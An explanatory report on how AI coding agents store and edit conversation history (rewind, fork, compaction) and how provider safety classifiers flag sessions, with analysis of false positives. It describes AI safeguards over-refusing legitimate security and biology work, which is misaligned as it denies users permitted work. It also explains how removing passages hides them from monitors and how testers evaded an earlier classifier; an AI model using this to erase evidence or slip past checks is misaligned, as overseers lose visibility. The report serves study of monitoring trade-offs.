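# Editing and Rewinding AI Agent Conversations: Recovery from False Alarms and Loss of Monitoring Evidence

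## How agent conversations are stored and edited

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and searching the web. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that work through a conversation: the user types a request, the model replies and calls tools, the tools return their output, and the user types again. A turn is one user message and the replies and tool calls that follow it. The context is the text the model reads when it produces its next reply. It consists of the messages so far, the tool results and the standing instructions.

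Both users and software can change the stored text of a conversation. An agent tool may let its user return to an earlier turn and continue without the later ones (a rewind), start a second line of conversation from a shared point (a fork), or replace a long stretch with a summary. Most edits are made because the agent has gone off course, or because long conversations cost money and lower the quality of the answers. AI companies also run automatic safety checks on conversations, and when a check wrongly flags legitimate work, removing the flagged passage can let the session continue. But the removal also hides the passage from any check that reads only the current version of the conversation. How much evidence is lost depends on where else a copy survives.

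### Stateless requests

A model retains nothing from one request to the next, so Claude Code resends the whole conversation each time. According to Anthropic's documentation on prompt caching, each request includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that open every request), background on the project, every earlier message and tool result, and the new message. Engineers call an interface that works this way stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's main programming interface (API) as stateless too. The caller sends the full history with every request unless a developer chooses otherwise.

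Each request resends the whole conversation, so the total number of tokens sent grows faster than the conversation itself. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers bill for. If each turn adds 10,000 tokens, a five-turn session ends with a context of about 50,000 tokens, but its five requests together send 10,000 + 20,000 + 30,000 + 40,000 + 50,000 = 150,000. In general, *n* equal turns of *k* tokens send roughly *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and real agents send more because each tool result goes back to the model in a further request. Prompt caching reduces the cost by storing the provider's processing of the opening part of a request and reusing it when the next request begins in exactly the same way.

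The user's software stores the list of messages, so it decides what the model reads, and the model has no second record to check the list against. Earlier assistant messages need not come from the model, since Anthropic tells developers that they may write them themselves. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers on stateless interfaces to store the history, choose the relevant parts for each call, and prune more heavily when the total gets too long. Because developers routinely select what to send, it is hard to treat an altered history as suspicious in itself.

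Anthropic has recently put one limit on this freedom. Its models reason before they answer, and the API returns that reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the caller sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, the API returns an error if the system prompt, the tools or any message before such a block has changed. On several models the rule covers only accounts opened since August 31, 2026, but it covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9 according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic wants to hinder distillation, the unauthorised training of one model on the outputs of another. Altering earlier turns is a common technique for doing this.

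The rule protects the reasoning more than the history, because developers can have the API discard the affected blocks instead of returning an error, and the API then accepts the edited conversation. Removing messages from the end of a conversation should not trigger the check, because everything before the remaining blocks is unchanged. Some interfaces depart further from the stateless pattern by storing the conversation on the provider's server, as Anthropic's message threads have done in beta since November 2, 2026.

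### Three copies of one history

Up to three copies of an agent's history can exist at once, and they may differ. One is the context, the list of messages the software will send to the model next, which does not keep a record of its earlier versions.

Claude Code continuously writes the transcript of a session to a plain-text file on the user's machine, so that the user can close the session and resume it later. Anthropic describes the format as one record per line, each holding a message, a tool call or result, a note of a request to the model, or housekeeping data. Transcripts are kept for 30 days by default, but users can change that period or delete a project's transcripts sooner with a single command. The file is an excellent record for a user reconstructing yesterday's work but a poor one for an outside reviewer, because the person under review controls it.

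The provider's log holds the inputs and outputs that reached its servers, and retention periods vary widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Data usage* lists five years for consumers who let the company train on their data and 30 days for those who do not. The standard period for business customers is also 30 days, but some have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them.

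Anthropic's statements about its API are harder to reconcile. In November 2025, *How long do you store my organization's data?* gave the standard as deletion within 30 days. In the newer *API and data retention*, the company says it does not keep conversation content by default, except on its Fable and Mythos models, where it requires 30 days' retention. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the session's inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. The log of an ordinary session may therefore not be kept at all, or be kept for a month or five years, and a flag can extend the shorter periods considerably.

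The prompt cache holds numerical representations and hashes in memory, which expire after five minutes or an hour without use, so it is not a fourth copy.

### What each operation changes

Altering or deleting a single message is the simplest edit for a developer who works directly with the API. The software changes its list of messages and sends the new version with the next request. The edit doesn't change what the provider logged from earlier requests, and a local transcript exists only if the developer's software keeps one. One good reason for such an edit is to remove secrets, personal data or injected text, meaning instructions that an outsider has planted in something the model reads. In developer documentation also titled *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic advises developers removing such material to delete every thinking block after its first appearance as well, presumably because the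 hidden reasoning may repeat it.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rewind menu lists every prompt of the session. When a user picks one and restores the conversation, Claude Code cuts the context back to that point and puts the text of the old prompt in the input box, where the user can edit it or send it again. Changing an earlier message this way means discarding everything after it, as the menu has no option to remove a single message from the middle. Rewinding does not change the provider's log. The shortened message list shows no sign of the removal, since on its own it matches the list of a session that had got no further.

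Anthropic states that the original messages stay in the local transcript after a summary, but it does not state on the same page that turns abandoned in a rewind stay too. The file format suggests that they do. According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, a set of unofficial notes, each line carries its own identifier and that of the message before it, so two messages can share a predecessor and one file can hold both the abandoned branch and the new one.

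The clear command removes more from the model's context than a rewind does, but it preserves more of the record. It starts a new session with an empty conversation, and Claude Code saves the previous session so the user can resume it. Forking copies the conversation so far into a new session with its own identifier, moves the user into the copy and leaves the original unchanged on disk. Anthropic recommends forking for trying another approach without losing the first. If a user resumes the same session in two terminal windows without forking, messages from both windows are interleaved in one transcript.

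Summarising is the only one of these operations that leaves a visible trace in the conversation. Claude Code can compress everything before or after a chosen prompt, and it puts a marker where the compressed messages were. The originals stay in the transcript, where the model can still look up details. When a user resumes a session that Claude Code has compacted (Anthropic's word, now common, for replacing conversation with a summary), the tool loads the last summary, the messages that were not summarised and everything since, but not the summarised messages. Claude Code obtains a summary by sending the whole history to the model in a separate request with an instruction at the end, so the provider receives the full text once more just before it drops out of the context.

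### Restoring files as well as words

Claude Code tracks an agent's changes to files separately from the conversation. Every user prompt creates a checkpoint, which records the state of the files that Claude Code's own editing functions have changed. When rewinding, the user can restore the code, the conversation, or both.

Restoring only the conversation or only the code can leave the two mismatched. If a user restores only the conversation, the project still contains work from turns that are no longer in the context, and the model comes across its own code with no record of having written it. If a user restores only the code, the context describes edits that no longer exist on disk. The rewind function in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents always restores only the files, and Anthropic notes that it leaves the conversation history and context intact.

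Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the last one was saved. Later attempts to restore can fail with a notice that no files were restored. Anthropic presents checkpoints as a way to recover quickly within a session and tells users to keep using version control, such as Git, for permanent history.

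Shell commands are the more serious gap. Agents use these text instructions to the operating system for much of their work, including deleting, moving and rewriting files, installing packages and running programs. A rewind does not undo their effects on files, with a narrow exception for a file that one of the editing tools had also modified in the main conversation. It does not normally undo edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job. It also usually leaves changes that the user makes by hand, and it skips files that are links to other files. Nor can it undo effects beyond the machine, such as a message that an agent has sent. A rewind can thus erase every mention of an action from the context while the result of the action remains.

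### Other coding agents

Codex works similarly, though OpenAI describes going back as a fork. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, as of May 2026, Codex stores transcripts on the user's machine. Pressing Escape twice opens the previous message for editing, pressing it again moves further back through the transcript, and pressing Enter forks the conversation from that point. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* also describes a separate fork command, which clones the conversation into a new thread and leaves the original transcript untouched. It also covers an "ephemeral" side conversation for a quick question and a command that replaces earlier turns with a summary. OpenAI refers users to their usual Git routine for rolling back files.

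Gemini CLI links files and conversation more closely. According to a copy of its manual hosted by Mintlify, it stores a complete snapshot of the files at each checkpoint in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own. It saves the conversation and the tool call in a companion record. Complete snapshots should in principle catch changes that Claude Code's checkpoints miss, including those made by shell commands. Users have to enable the feature in their settings.

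Agent tools differ in how much they remove when a user deletes a session. Google's *Session management* describes a command and a single keystroke for deleting a saved Gemini CLI session. According to another page of the manual at Mintlify, this also deletes the session's plans, task trackers, tool outputs and activity logs. In at least one comparable case, Claude Code keeps the transcript on disk when a user deletes a session that ran in the background. Gemini CLI's behaviour is better for privacy, but it leaves nothing on the machine for a later reviewer to check.

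### Edits that software makes by itself

Much context editing happens without any decision by the user. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its recall starts to worsen before it reaches that limit. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, cites studies in which models recall a given piece of information less accurately as the surrounding text grows. The guide's demonstration agent reads eight research reviews of about 41,000 tokens each, or about 329,000 in total. Most of that text is tool output, which the agent could fetch again.

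Tool-result clearing removes this kind of bulk. Anthropic calls it context editing, a term this report uses more broadly for any change to what the model will read next. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts by default once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens. The API replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The record of each call stays, so the context still shows that the agent opened a certain file but not what it contained. Developers can change both numbers, exempt particular tools, or clear the details of the calls as well. Three of He's reviews come to about 123,000 tokens, so an agent that read all eight in a row on the default settings would end with the last three and placeholders for the rest.

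Compaction is less selective. It combines user messages, replies, tool calls, results and even earlier summaries into one new summary, a process He calls "lossy by design". In Anthropic's example, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. The default instruction for the summary covers what the model needs to continue the work: the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences. It has no heading for requests that the model declined, so a record of one survives only if the model happens to include it.

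Anthropic now offers several versions of compaction. Its *Compaction overview* recommends compaction on demand, in which the developer's software chooses when to compact. The main automatic and semi-automatic methods compare as follows.

| Method | Where it runs | What starts it | What the model reads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-result clearing | Anthropic's server | 100,000 tokens by default | The conversation, with placeholders for old tool results |
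| Compaction at a threshold | Anthropic's server | 150,000 tokens by default (March 2026) | A summary and whatever follows it |
| Compaction on demand | The server writes the summary; the developer's software swaps it in | A request from the developer's software | A summary and any recent turns the developer keeps |
| Compaction in Anthropic's developer toolkit | The developer's software, which asks the model for a summary | 100,000 tokens by default | A summary alone |

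Where the history is edited affects whether a safety check on the provider's side could read the uncut version. When clearing runs on the server, the user's software keeps storing and sending the complete history, and the API trims it just before it reaches the model. The same is true of compaction at a threshold if the software follows the basic pattern in Anthropic's *Compaction*, appending each response to its list while the API drops every message before the summary. In both cases the provider receives more than the model reads, so a safety check could read the full history. When the developer's software replaces the history with a summary, later requests contain only the summary, so a check on them could not read the original text, which the provider has only if it kept the earlier requests.

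Server-side clearing also leaves a small record in the API response, which gives the number of tool results cleared and tokens saved.

Claude Code compacts long conversations automatically and may do so while a session is idle. It also drops batches of the oldest images when a request nears the attachment limit. OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted summary that carries the earlier state forward and that OpenAI does not intend people to read. A human reviewer would learn very little about the early turns from a transcript that has this summary in their place. Inspect is testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, compaction in Inspect instead affects only the model's input, and the agent retains the core history with all its messages.

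Anthropic at first based its case for automatic editing on its own measurements. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, its September 2025 announcement, reported that clearing alone improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks for agents. Clearing combined with a memory tool, which lets the model save notes to files outside the context, improved it by 39%. In a separate test of 100-turn web searches, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded the context limit. Anthropic chose the tests and the results are for models of that time, so they are better evidence of why the practice spread than of how much it helps today.

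### A five-turn session rewound to turn three

Suppose a developer on a business account with 30-day retention uses Claude Code to repair a login page. In turn 1 the developer asks why the tests fail, and in turn 2 asks which module is at fault. The agent rewrites the module in turn 3, deletes a folder of old test data with a shell command in turn 4, and writes new tests in turn 5. The developer dislikes the rewrite, so they open the rewind menu, select the turn 3 prompt, restore both code and conversation, and send a reworded request.

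| Copy | Before the rewind | After the rewind and the new request |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Turns 1 to 5 | Turns 1 and 2, new turn 3 |
| Transcript on the developer's machine | Turns 1 to 5 | Turns 1 and 2, new turn 3, and probably old turns 3 to 5 as an abandoned branch |
| Provider's log | Requests and replies for turns 1 to 5 | All of these, plus the request and reply for new turn 3 |

If each turn sends one request, the prompt of old turn 3 appears three times in the provider's log, because the requests for turns 3, 4 and 5 each included it. The sixth request contains none of it. If the developer had summarised from turn 3 onward, the sixth request would have included a summary of the old turns. If the developer had forked the session from the end of turn 2, the original would have stayed intact under its own identifier. Under zero data retention, the last row of the table would be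 empty in both columns, unless Anthropic had kept the material because of a flag.

The project files match none of the three copies. Claude Code has undone the rewrite and the new tests, but the folder of test data is still missing. The agent removed it in turn 4, which is no longer in its context, so if it looks for the folder, it won't be able to see why it is gone. By default, Claude Code deletes the transcript and the file snapshots after about 30 days, and Anthropic's standard retention period for the log is the same. After that, the missing folder may be the only remaining sign that turn 4 took place.

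## How monitors judge a conversation and why one flag can block a session

Each request from Claude Code contains the whole conversation, so a safety check on any request rereads everything that came before. Anthropic runs these checks with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and harmful. A classifier flags a conversation that it judges may break a rule, and a flag on legitimate work is a false positive. One false positive can block every later turn of an agent session, because the passage that caused it stays in the context and the classifier reads it again with each new request.

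### What the classifier reads

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company's classifiers run on every user request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services, and memory (notes the assistant carries over from earlier conversations). Text that users never typed can therefore trigger a flag. This matters more for coding agents than for chatbots because so much of an agent's context is tool output.

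A flag can come at the start of a session. Claude Code's first request includes the project's CLAUDE.md file, where developers keep standing instructions, and the status of its Git repository. Anthropic warns that the presence of security or biology material in a repository can alone set off the classifier. Developers can start a session without their customisations to see whether those are the cause, but the request still includes the Git status and directory names.

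*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, describes a simple full-conversation classifier. In a single call, a language model receives its role as a content moderator, a detailed definition of the harmful category, and the full conversation. The model compares the conversation with the criteria, checks its answer against positive and negative examples, and revises it if they conflict. The conversation counts as harmful if either the user's intent or the content meets the definition. The model gives the whole conversation one label, which does not identify the turn responsible.

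A monitor that read less of the conversation would be easier to fool. An earlier Anthropic system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply, which did not see the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers got past this system with replies that looked harmless on their own and were harmful only in light of the prompt. Anthropic's researchers then tried an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the full conversation.

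They compared the two systems by having testers seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate per query. The size of the improvement is uncertain because testers found only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and the systems guarded different Claude models. Still, a plausible reason for the improvement is that the exchange classifier judges each message together with what came before it, which is also why a harmless message can fail the check.

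### When the check runs

An exchange classifier checks the prompt before the model starts its reply. It then checks each batch of tokens as the model generates it, along with everything that precedes the batch. A flag can therefore stop a reply before it starts or partway through.

Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put one that uses less compute in front of it. In one version, this first classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a more accurate classifier. Only the more accurate classifier could cause a refusal, so many false alarms from the first were tolerable.

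In the final version, the low-compute classifier is a linear probe, which uses numbers the main model has already computed while producing its reply. At each token *t*, the probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers, *z*ₜ = *W*·*ψ*ₜ + *b*, and converts it into a probability of harm. During training, the researchers average *z* over a window of consecutive tokens so that one odd word does not get a whole exchange flagged. They also train the probe to treat text as harmless until later context makes it harmful. A session can therefore pass for many turns and then fail, even though its early turns have not changed.

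The paper covers weapons of mass destruction, and the cybersecurity classifiers that programmers mostly encounter may work differently. Other monitors, such as OpenAI's asynchronous monitoring of agents, check conversations after the reply has been sent, so they cannot stop it.

### What follows a flag

When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the API returns a refusal and usually names a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and general harms. Anthropic warns that benign or beneficial work can trigger four of these, but gives no such warning for the extraction category. The API returns the refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. If the refusal arrives partway through a reply, Anthropic tells developers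 to discard the unfinished text.

For many flags, the software can fall back by sending the same request to a less capable model. Anthropic's apps do this by default and show a notice, but developers using the API have to turn it on. The fallback model depends on the flag's category and on which model refused.

| Model that refused | After a cybersecurity flag | After a biology flag |
|---|---|---|
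| Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Refusal |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Refusal |

The session then stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. If a biology flag moves a session from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, the next biology flag results in a refusal, because Opus 5 has its own biology classifiers and no model to fall back on. Anthropic describes frequent fallbacks in security and biology work as expected routing and "not an account flag".

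Each helper agent sends its own requests and can get its own refusals. Users can set Claude Code to ask them before it switches models, but it does not pause to ask when the switch would be for a helper agent. Under that setting, the helper fails, and the main agent has to decide what to do about the unfinished job.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, describes real-time safeguards that may block or limit some outputs. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that, under the policy, such a block alone does not mean the user has broken a rule.

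### Why the same refusal comes back

Suppose that in turn 3 of a session, an agent opens a file of known login attacks that the developer keeps as test data, and the classifier flags it. When the developer types "carry on", the new request contains turns 1 to 3, including the file, followed by that message. The classifier processes the file again and will probably flag it again.

According to Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code, the check evaluates the full conversation, so a new message in the same session "usually re-triggers the same refusal". Closing the session doesn't help, because Claude Code rebuilds the context from the transcript on disk, which still contains the offending passage. Anthropic mainly recommends rewinding to a point before the flagged turn.

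The security researcher Tim Becker ran into this in April 2026, when he tried to resume several sessions of exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and got the same error every time, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026). Other users found that Claude Code rejected simple follow-up messages because of something earlier in the conversation.

Users of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, got similar refusals that month. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user reported that the message "hello!" was blocked in an assembly-line scheduling project. Another was blocked repeatedly for sending "Go ahead." to approve a plan the model had proposed. A reply on Cursor's behalf said that Anthropic's filter looks at the full chat and the codebase, so even harmless messages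 can be blocked. Some users suspected a bug in Cursor instead, and the thread doesn't settle which explanation fits which case.

Anthropic's API also assumes that a declined conversation will keep being declined. After a fallback, it remembers for about an hour which model served the conversation. It stores that model's name with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the conversation's opening, and sends later requests straight to that model if they allow fallback. This is meant to avoid paying for an attempt that "would predictably be declined again on every turn". The design is better evidence that refusals persist than complaints are, since Anthropic can see how often repeat attempts fail. Repeated refusals aren't certain, however, because policy checks vary by model and another model may accept the same conversation.

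In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to asking for approval each time only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one blocked action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but does not give the share of blocks that were mistaken. A mistaken block does less harm than a mistaken flag on a whole session, because it stops one action and leaves the conversation usable.

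### How false positives add up

Longer sessions give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each turn has probability *p* of a false positive and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1% and 100 turns, that chance is about 9.5%.

| False-positive rate per turn | 20 turns | 100 turns | 500 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
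| 0.05% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.38% | 7.3% | 32% | 85% |

If the check runs on every request, *n* should count requests, and an agent may send many in a turn. Even with a false positive rate of 0.05% per request, a session of 100 turns with ten requests each would have a 39% chance of at least one false positive.

The formula assumes that checks are independent, but in a real session they aren't, because the classifier reads mostly the same text each time. After a flag, the chance of another on the next turn rises from *p* to nearly 1. With independent checks at 0.1%, a session of 100 turns would lose 0.1 turns on average. If the first flag instead blocks its own turn and every later one, turn *t* is lost with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ, and summing over 100 turns gives an average loss of 4.9 turns. The chance of at least one flag is the same in both cases,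 but persistence makes the average loss almost fifty times larger.

Before the first flag, the dependence helps the user. Text that has passed once will probably pass again, so a new turn adds risk mainly through its new text. The formula is therefore likely to overstate the risk of a flag in a session whose content stays harmless.

The risk of a false positive also differs greatly between sessions. Suppose 1% of sessions deal with security and have a 5% chance of a false positive per turn, while the rest have none. The average is again 0.05% per turn, but over 100 turns more than 99% of the security sessions would be falsely flagged at least once. That is about 1% of all sessions, compared with the 4.9% that the formula gives for the same average. A tool can therefore have a low overall false positive rate and still be nearly unusable for one profession.

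### Published error rates

The best published figures come from Cunningham and colleagues. They ran their final system in "shadow" on live traffic, scoring exchanges without acting on the result, and it flagged 0.05% of them. The earlier system had refused 0.38%. These figures include correct flags, so the final system's false positives made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. But the figures cover only weapons of mass destruction and average over all kinds of users, so a programmer who works with security tools can't use them to estimate their own risk of a false alarm.

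A monitor's flag rate also depends partly on the threshold its developers choose. Before comparing two of their systems, the researchers set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A stricter threshold would have caught more attacks and stopped more legitimate work.

Anthropic indicates which of its current classifiers produce fewer false positives but gives no numbers. As of September 2026, it reports low volumes of false positives in biology, the development of competing models and the extraction of reasoning, and it charges for some refusals in those categories. This implies that the false-positive rate is higher in cybersecurity, the category coding agents are most likely to trigger.

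Low volumes across all traffic don't guarantee low rates for specialists. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological sequences, tested three older Claude models on 844 records, including toxins and benign sequences.

| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

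On this test, Sonnet 5 refused benign sequences almost six times as often as Opus 4.8 but refused only slightly more toxins. Haiku 4.5 assessed every sequence and let all the toxins through. It rejected only one sequence, a benign one that it said contained invalid codes. The sample is far from ordinary traffic, and the refusals may have come from the models themselves as well as from separate classifiers, so the results are a poor guide to how often a typical user meets a false positive. They do show how much the rate can depend on the model and the subject.

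When misuse is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the classifier is accurate. The paper on labelling consistency uses a base rate of 0.88% for harassment in production traffic. At that rate, 88 of every 10,000 conversations would contain harassment. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of harassment and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag about 79 of those 88 conversations and about 99 of the other 9,912, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes. The share of mistaken flags grows as misuse gets rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier with the same 90% catch rate would be wrong in about 85% of its flags, even with a false-positive rate of only 0.05%.

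### Complaints and cases

Over the same period, GitHub reports of Claude Code treating apparently benign material as a policy violation rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026. The April figure comes from SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, and the earlier one from *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, an unofficial user guide. Both credit The Register.

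Such a count does not include how many people used Claude Code in either period or how many requests they sent, so growth in use could account for part of the rise. Most people who meet a block probably never report it, while publicity about a problem encourages others to do so. Some of the increase is likely to be real, since Opus 4.7 had stricter cybersecurity safeguards than Opus 4.6, according to the reply on Cursor's forum, but knowing that the safeguards became stricter is not enough to work out the error rate.

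A complaint also doesn't prove that the block was a mistake. One user in the Cursor thread decided that Opus 4.7 had been right to object, because the request could have looked like an attempt to build bias into a system. Other complaints are about the rule itself. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026), developers object to "a blanket category rule against 'games'" that stops commissioned work. If the tool is applying its rule as intended, these blocks aren't false positives, even if the policy is unpopular.

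The individual cases are more informative about the kind of work that gets caught. Most of them sit close to security without being attacks:

- *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a block on a question about new options for Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments.
- The unofficial guide links to GitHub reports about installing firmware on devices, running routine system audits and hardening one's own software against attack.
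- SC Media's examples include teaching material for a cybersecurity lab and prompts in Russian.

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, a senior product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. This is the clearest conflict with Anthropic's stated policy, because its guidance on cybersecurity safeguards lists patching known issues and finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the tasks open to all users. Cornelißen points out that this is one person's experience and that the post doesn't name the model. The engineer finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

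None of these figures covers OpenAI's coding tools, and the anecdotes conflict. One Cursor user gave up on Opus 4.7 and switched to GPT, while another hoped that Opus would not become as restrictive as GPT already was. A more formal comparison, which Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs, measured missed attacks rather than false alarms. In 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions, none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. These results do not show which tool blocks more legitimate work, since a check can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything.

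Anthropic accepts some false positives on purpose. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) calls the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 "deliberately conservative". For some requests, Anthropic at first limited the model's answers without telling the user. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company said that invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false positives, while visible ones have to be more robust because people can probe them. It still called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and replaced it with a fallback that users can see.

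## Rewinding to recover from a false alarm

In its Claude Code error reference, Anthropic advises users who get a Usage Policy refusal to rewind to a checkpoint before the turn that triggered it, then rephrase the request or take a different approach. It gives the same advice for cybersecurity flags and for replies that its output filter cuts off. In versions before 2.1.219, the refusal message itself included instructions to press Escape twice and edit the last message, or to start a new session.

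Anthropic gives users of the Claude apps similar advice for when a flag has moved a conversation to a less capable model. If the user switches back, the original request may trigger the same flag again, but "editing your previous message before retrying often helps". *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* repeats this advice for the Fable models, whose safeguards Anthropic calls "intentionally broad".

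Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives API developers firmer instructions. They must remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history entirely, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Anthropic also recommends that software do this automatically whenever it detects a refusal, and its sample program empties the list of messages. Such software drops the flagged passage from the context before anyone has considered whether the flag was right.

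Anthropic also recommends rewinding to fix several problems unrelated to safety, such as an oversized attachment or a damaged sequence of tool calls. In each case, one bad item in the history makes every later request fail, and the user can continue by rewinding to a point before that item. A false positive blocks a session in the same way, so rewinding works there too.

### Why it works for an honest user

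Rewinding removes the passage that triggered the false alarm from the text the classifier checks next. The rest of the conversation has already passed the classifier without a flag. The only new text is the reworded request, so another flag is unlikely if that request is harmless.

In a 100-turn session with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn, rewinding immediately after a flag cuts the average loss from 4.9 turns to about 0.1, provided the new request passes. Clearing the session would also unblock it, but would discard around 50 turns of context on average in a flagged session, because the first flag is about equally likely to come at any turn.

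Sending the same request again is less reliable, though advice differs. In *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that a harmless request to generate a word list was blocked. A reply on Cursor's behalf called the block a false positive and suggested retrying first, since such blocks are often temporary. Anthropic, however, tells developers that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually results in another refusal.

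Both may be right, but about different flags. A model words its reply a little differently each time, so a flag on the reply may not recur. Claude Code automatically re-sends a request once if the output filter stops a reply very early. But a file in the context is identical on every attempt, so a flag on it is more likely to recur.

### A firmware session flagged at turn 40

The unofficial guide *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* summarises reports from users whose sessions stopped while they were installing firmware on their own boards. In another report, a 17,000-line blocklist alone triggered the classifier. The following example combines the two.

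Suppose a developer is using Claude Code with Opus 5.5 to prepare ten circuit boards that they own. Over 39 turns, the agent has written an installation script and finished three boards. At 5,000 tokens a turn, the context has reached 195,000 tokens. In turn 40, the agent installs the firmware on the fourth board and burns its eFuses, which are fuses on a chip that software can set only once. It then opens a long blocklist to check the board's network settings, and the request containing the file triggers a cybersecurity flag.

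By default, Claude Code would now switch to Opus 4.8 and continue, but this developer has set it to ask first. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Claude Code then pauses and lets the developer either switch models or edit the prompt and retry. The developer could also clear the session or report the mistake.

| Route | Work lost | Delay | What Anthropic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind to before turn 40 | The conversation of turn 40 | A minute or so | A shorter version of the conversation followed the refusal |
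| Clear the session | The context of all 40 turns | The time it takes to brief the agent again | A new conversation followed the refusal |
| Continue on Opus 4.8 | None, but a less capable model does the rest | Almost none | Whether Opus 4.8's safeguards let the same request through |
| Report the error | None | The session stays blocked until the developer takes another route | The user thinks the flag was wrong, and why |

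Rewinding is quick and inexpensive. The request after the rewind begins with the same 39 turns as before, so the provider can reuse its cached processing of them if the cache has not expired. That cache can't be reused after a switch to another model, and Anthropic gives customers a credit to offset the added cost.

Clearing leaves the project files unchanged and the old conversation on disk. Until the user exits Claude Code, the rewind menu also has an entry that leads back to the cleared session. But the old conversation still contains the blocklist, so reopening it would bring the problem back. The developer instead has to explain the boards, the script and the remaining steps to the agent from scratch. According to PiunikaWeb, one person in the security field described having to restart like this as "absolutely obnoxious".

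Continuing on Opus 4.8 is quickest, and a less capable model may be good enough to run a finished script on six more boards. But the blocklist stays in the context, so the developer may get the same flag after returning to Opus 5.5. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and could also decline the request, in which case the developer would still have to edit the prompt or start a new session.

The routes differ most in what the provider learns from them. Anthropic knows about the refusal in every case, because its own classifier made it, but it doesn't automatically know that the refusal was a mistake. A rewind is ambiguous evidence, since the developer may have dropped the blocklist because the job didn't need it, and someone planning an attack may have dropped a request so they could reword it less openly. Opus 4.8 accepting the request is only slightly more informative, because Anthropic sets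 each model's safeguards according to what that model can do.

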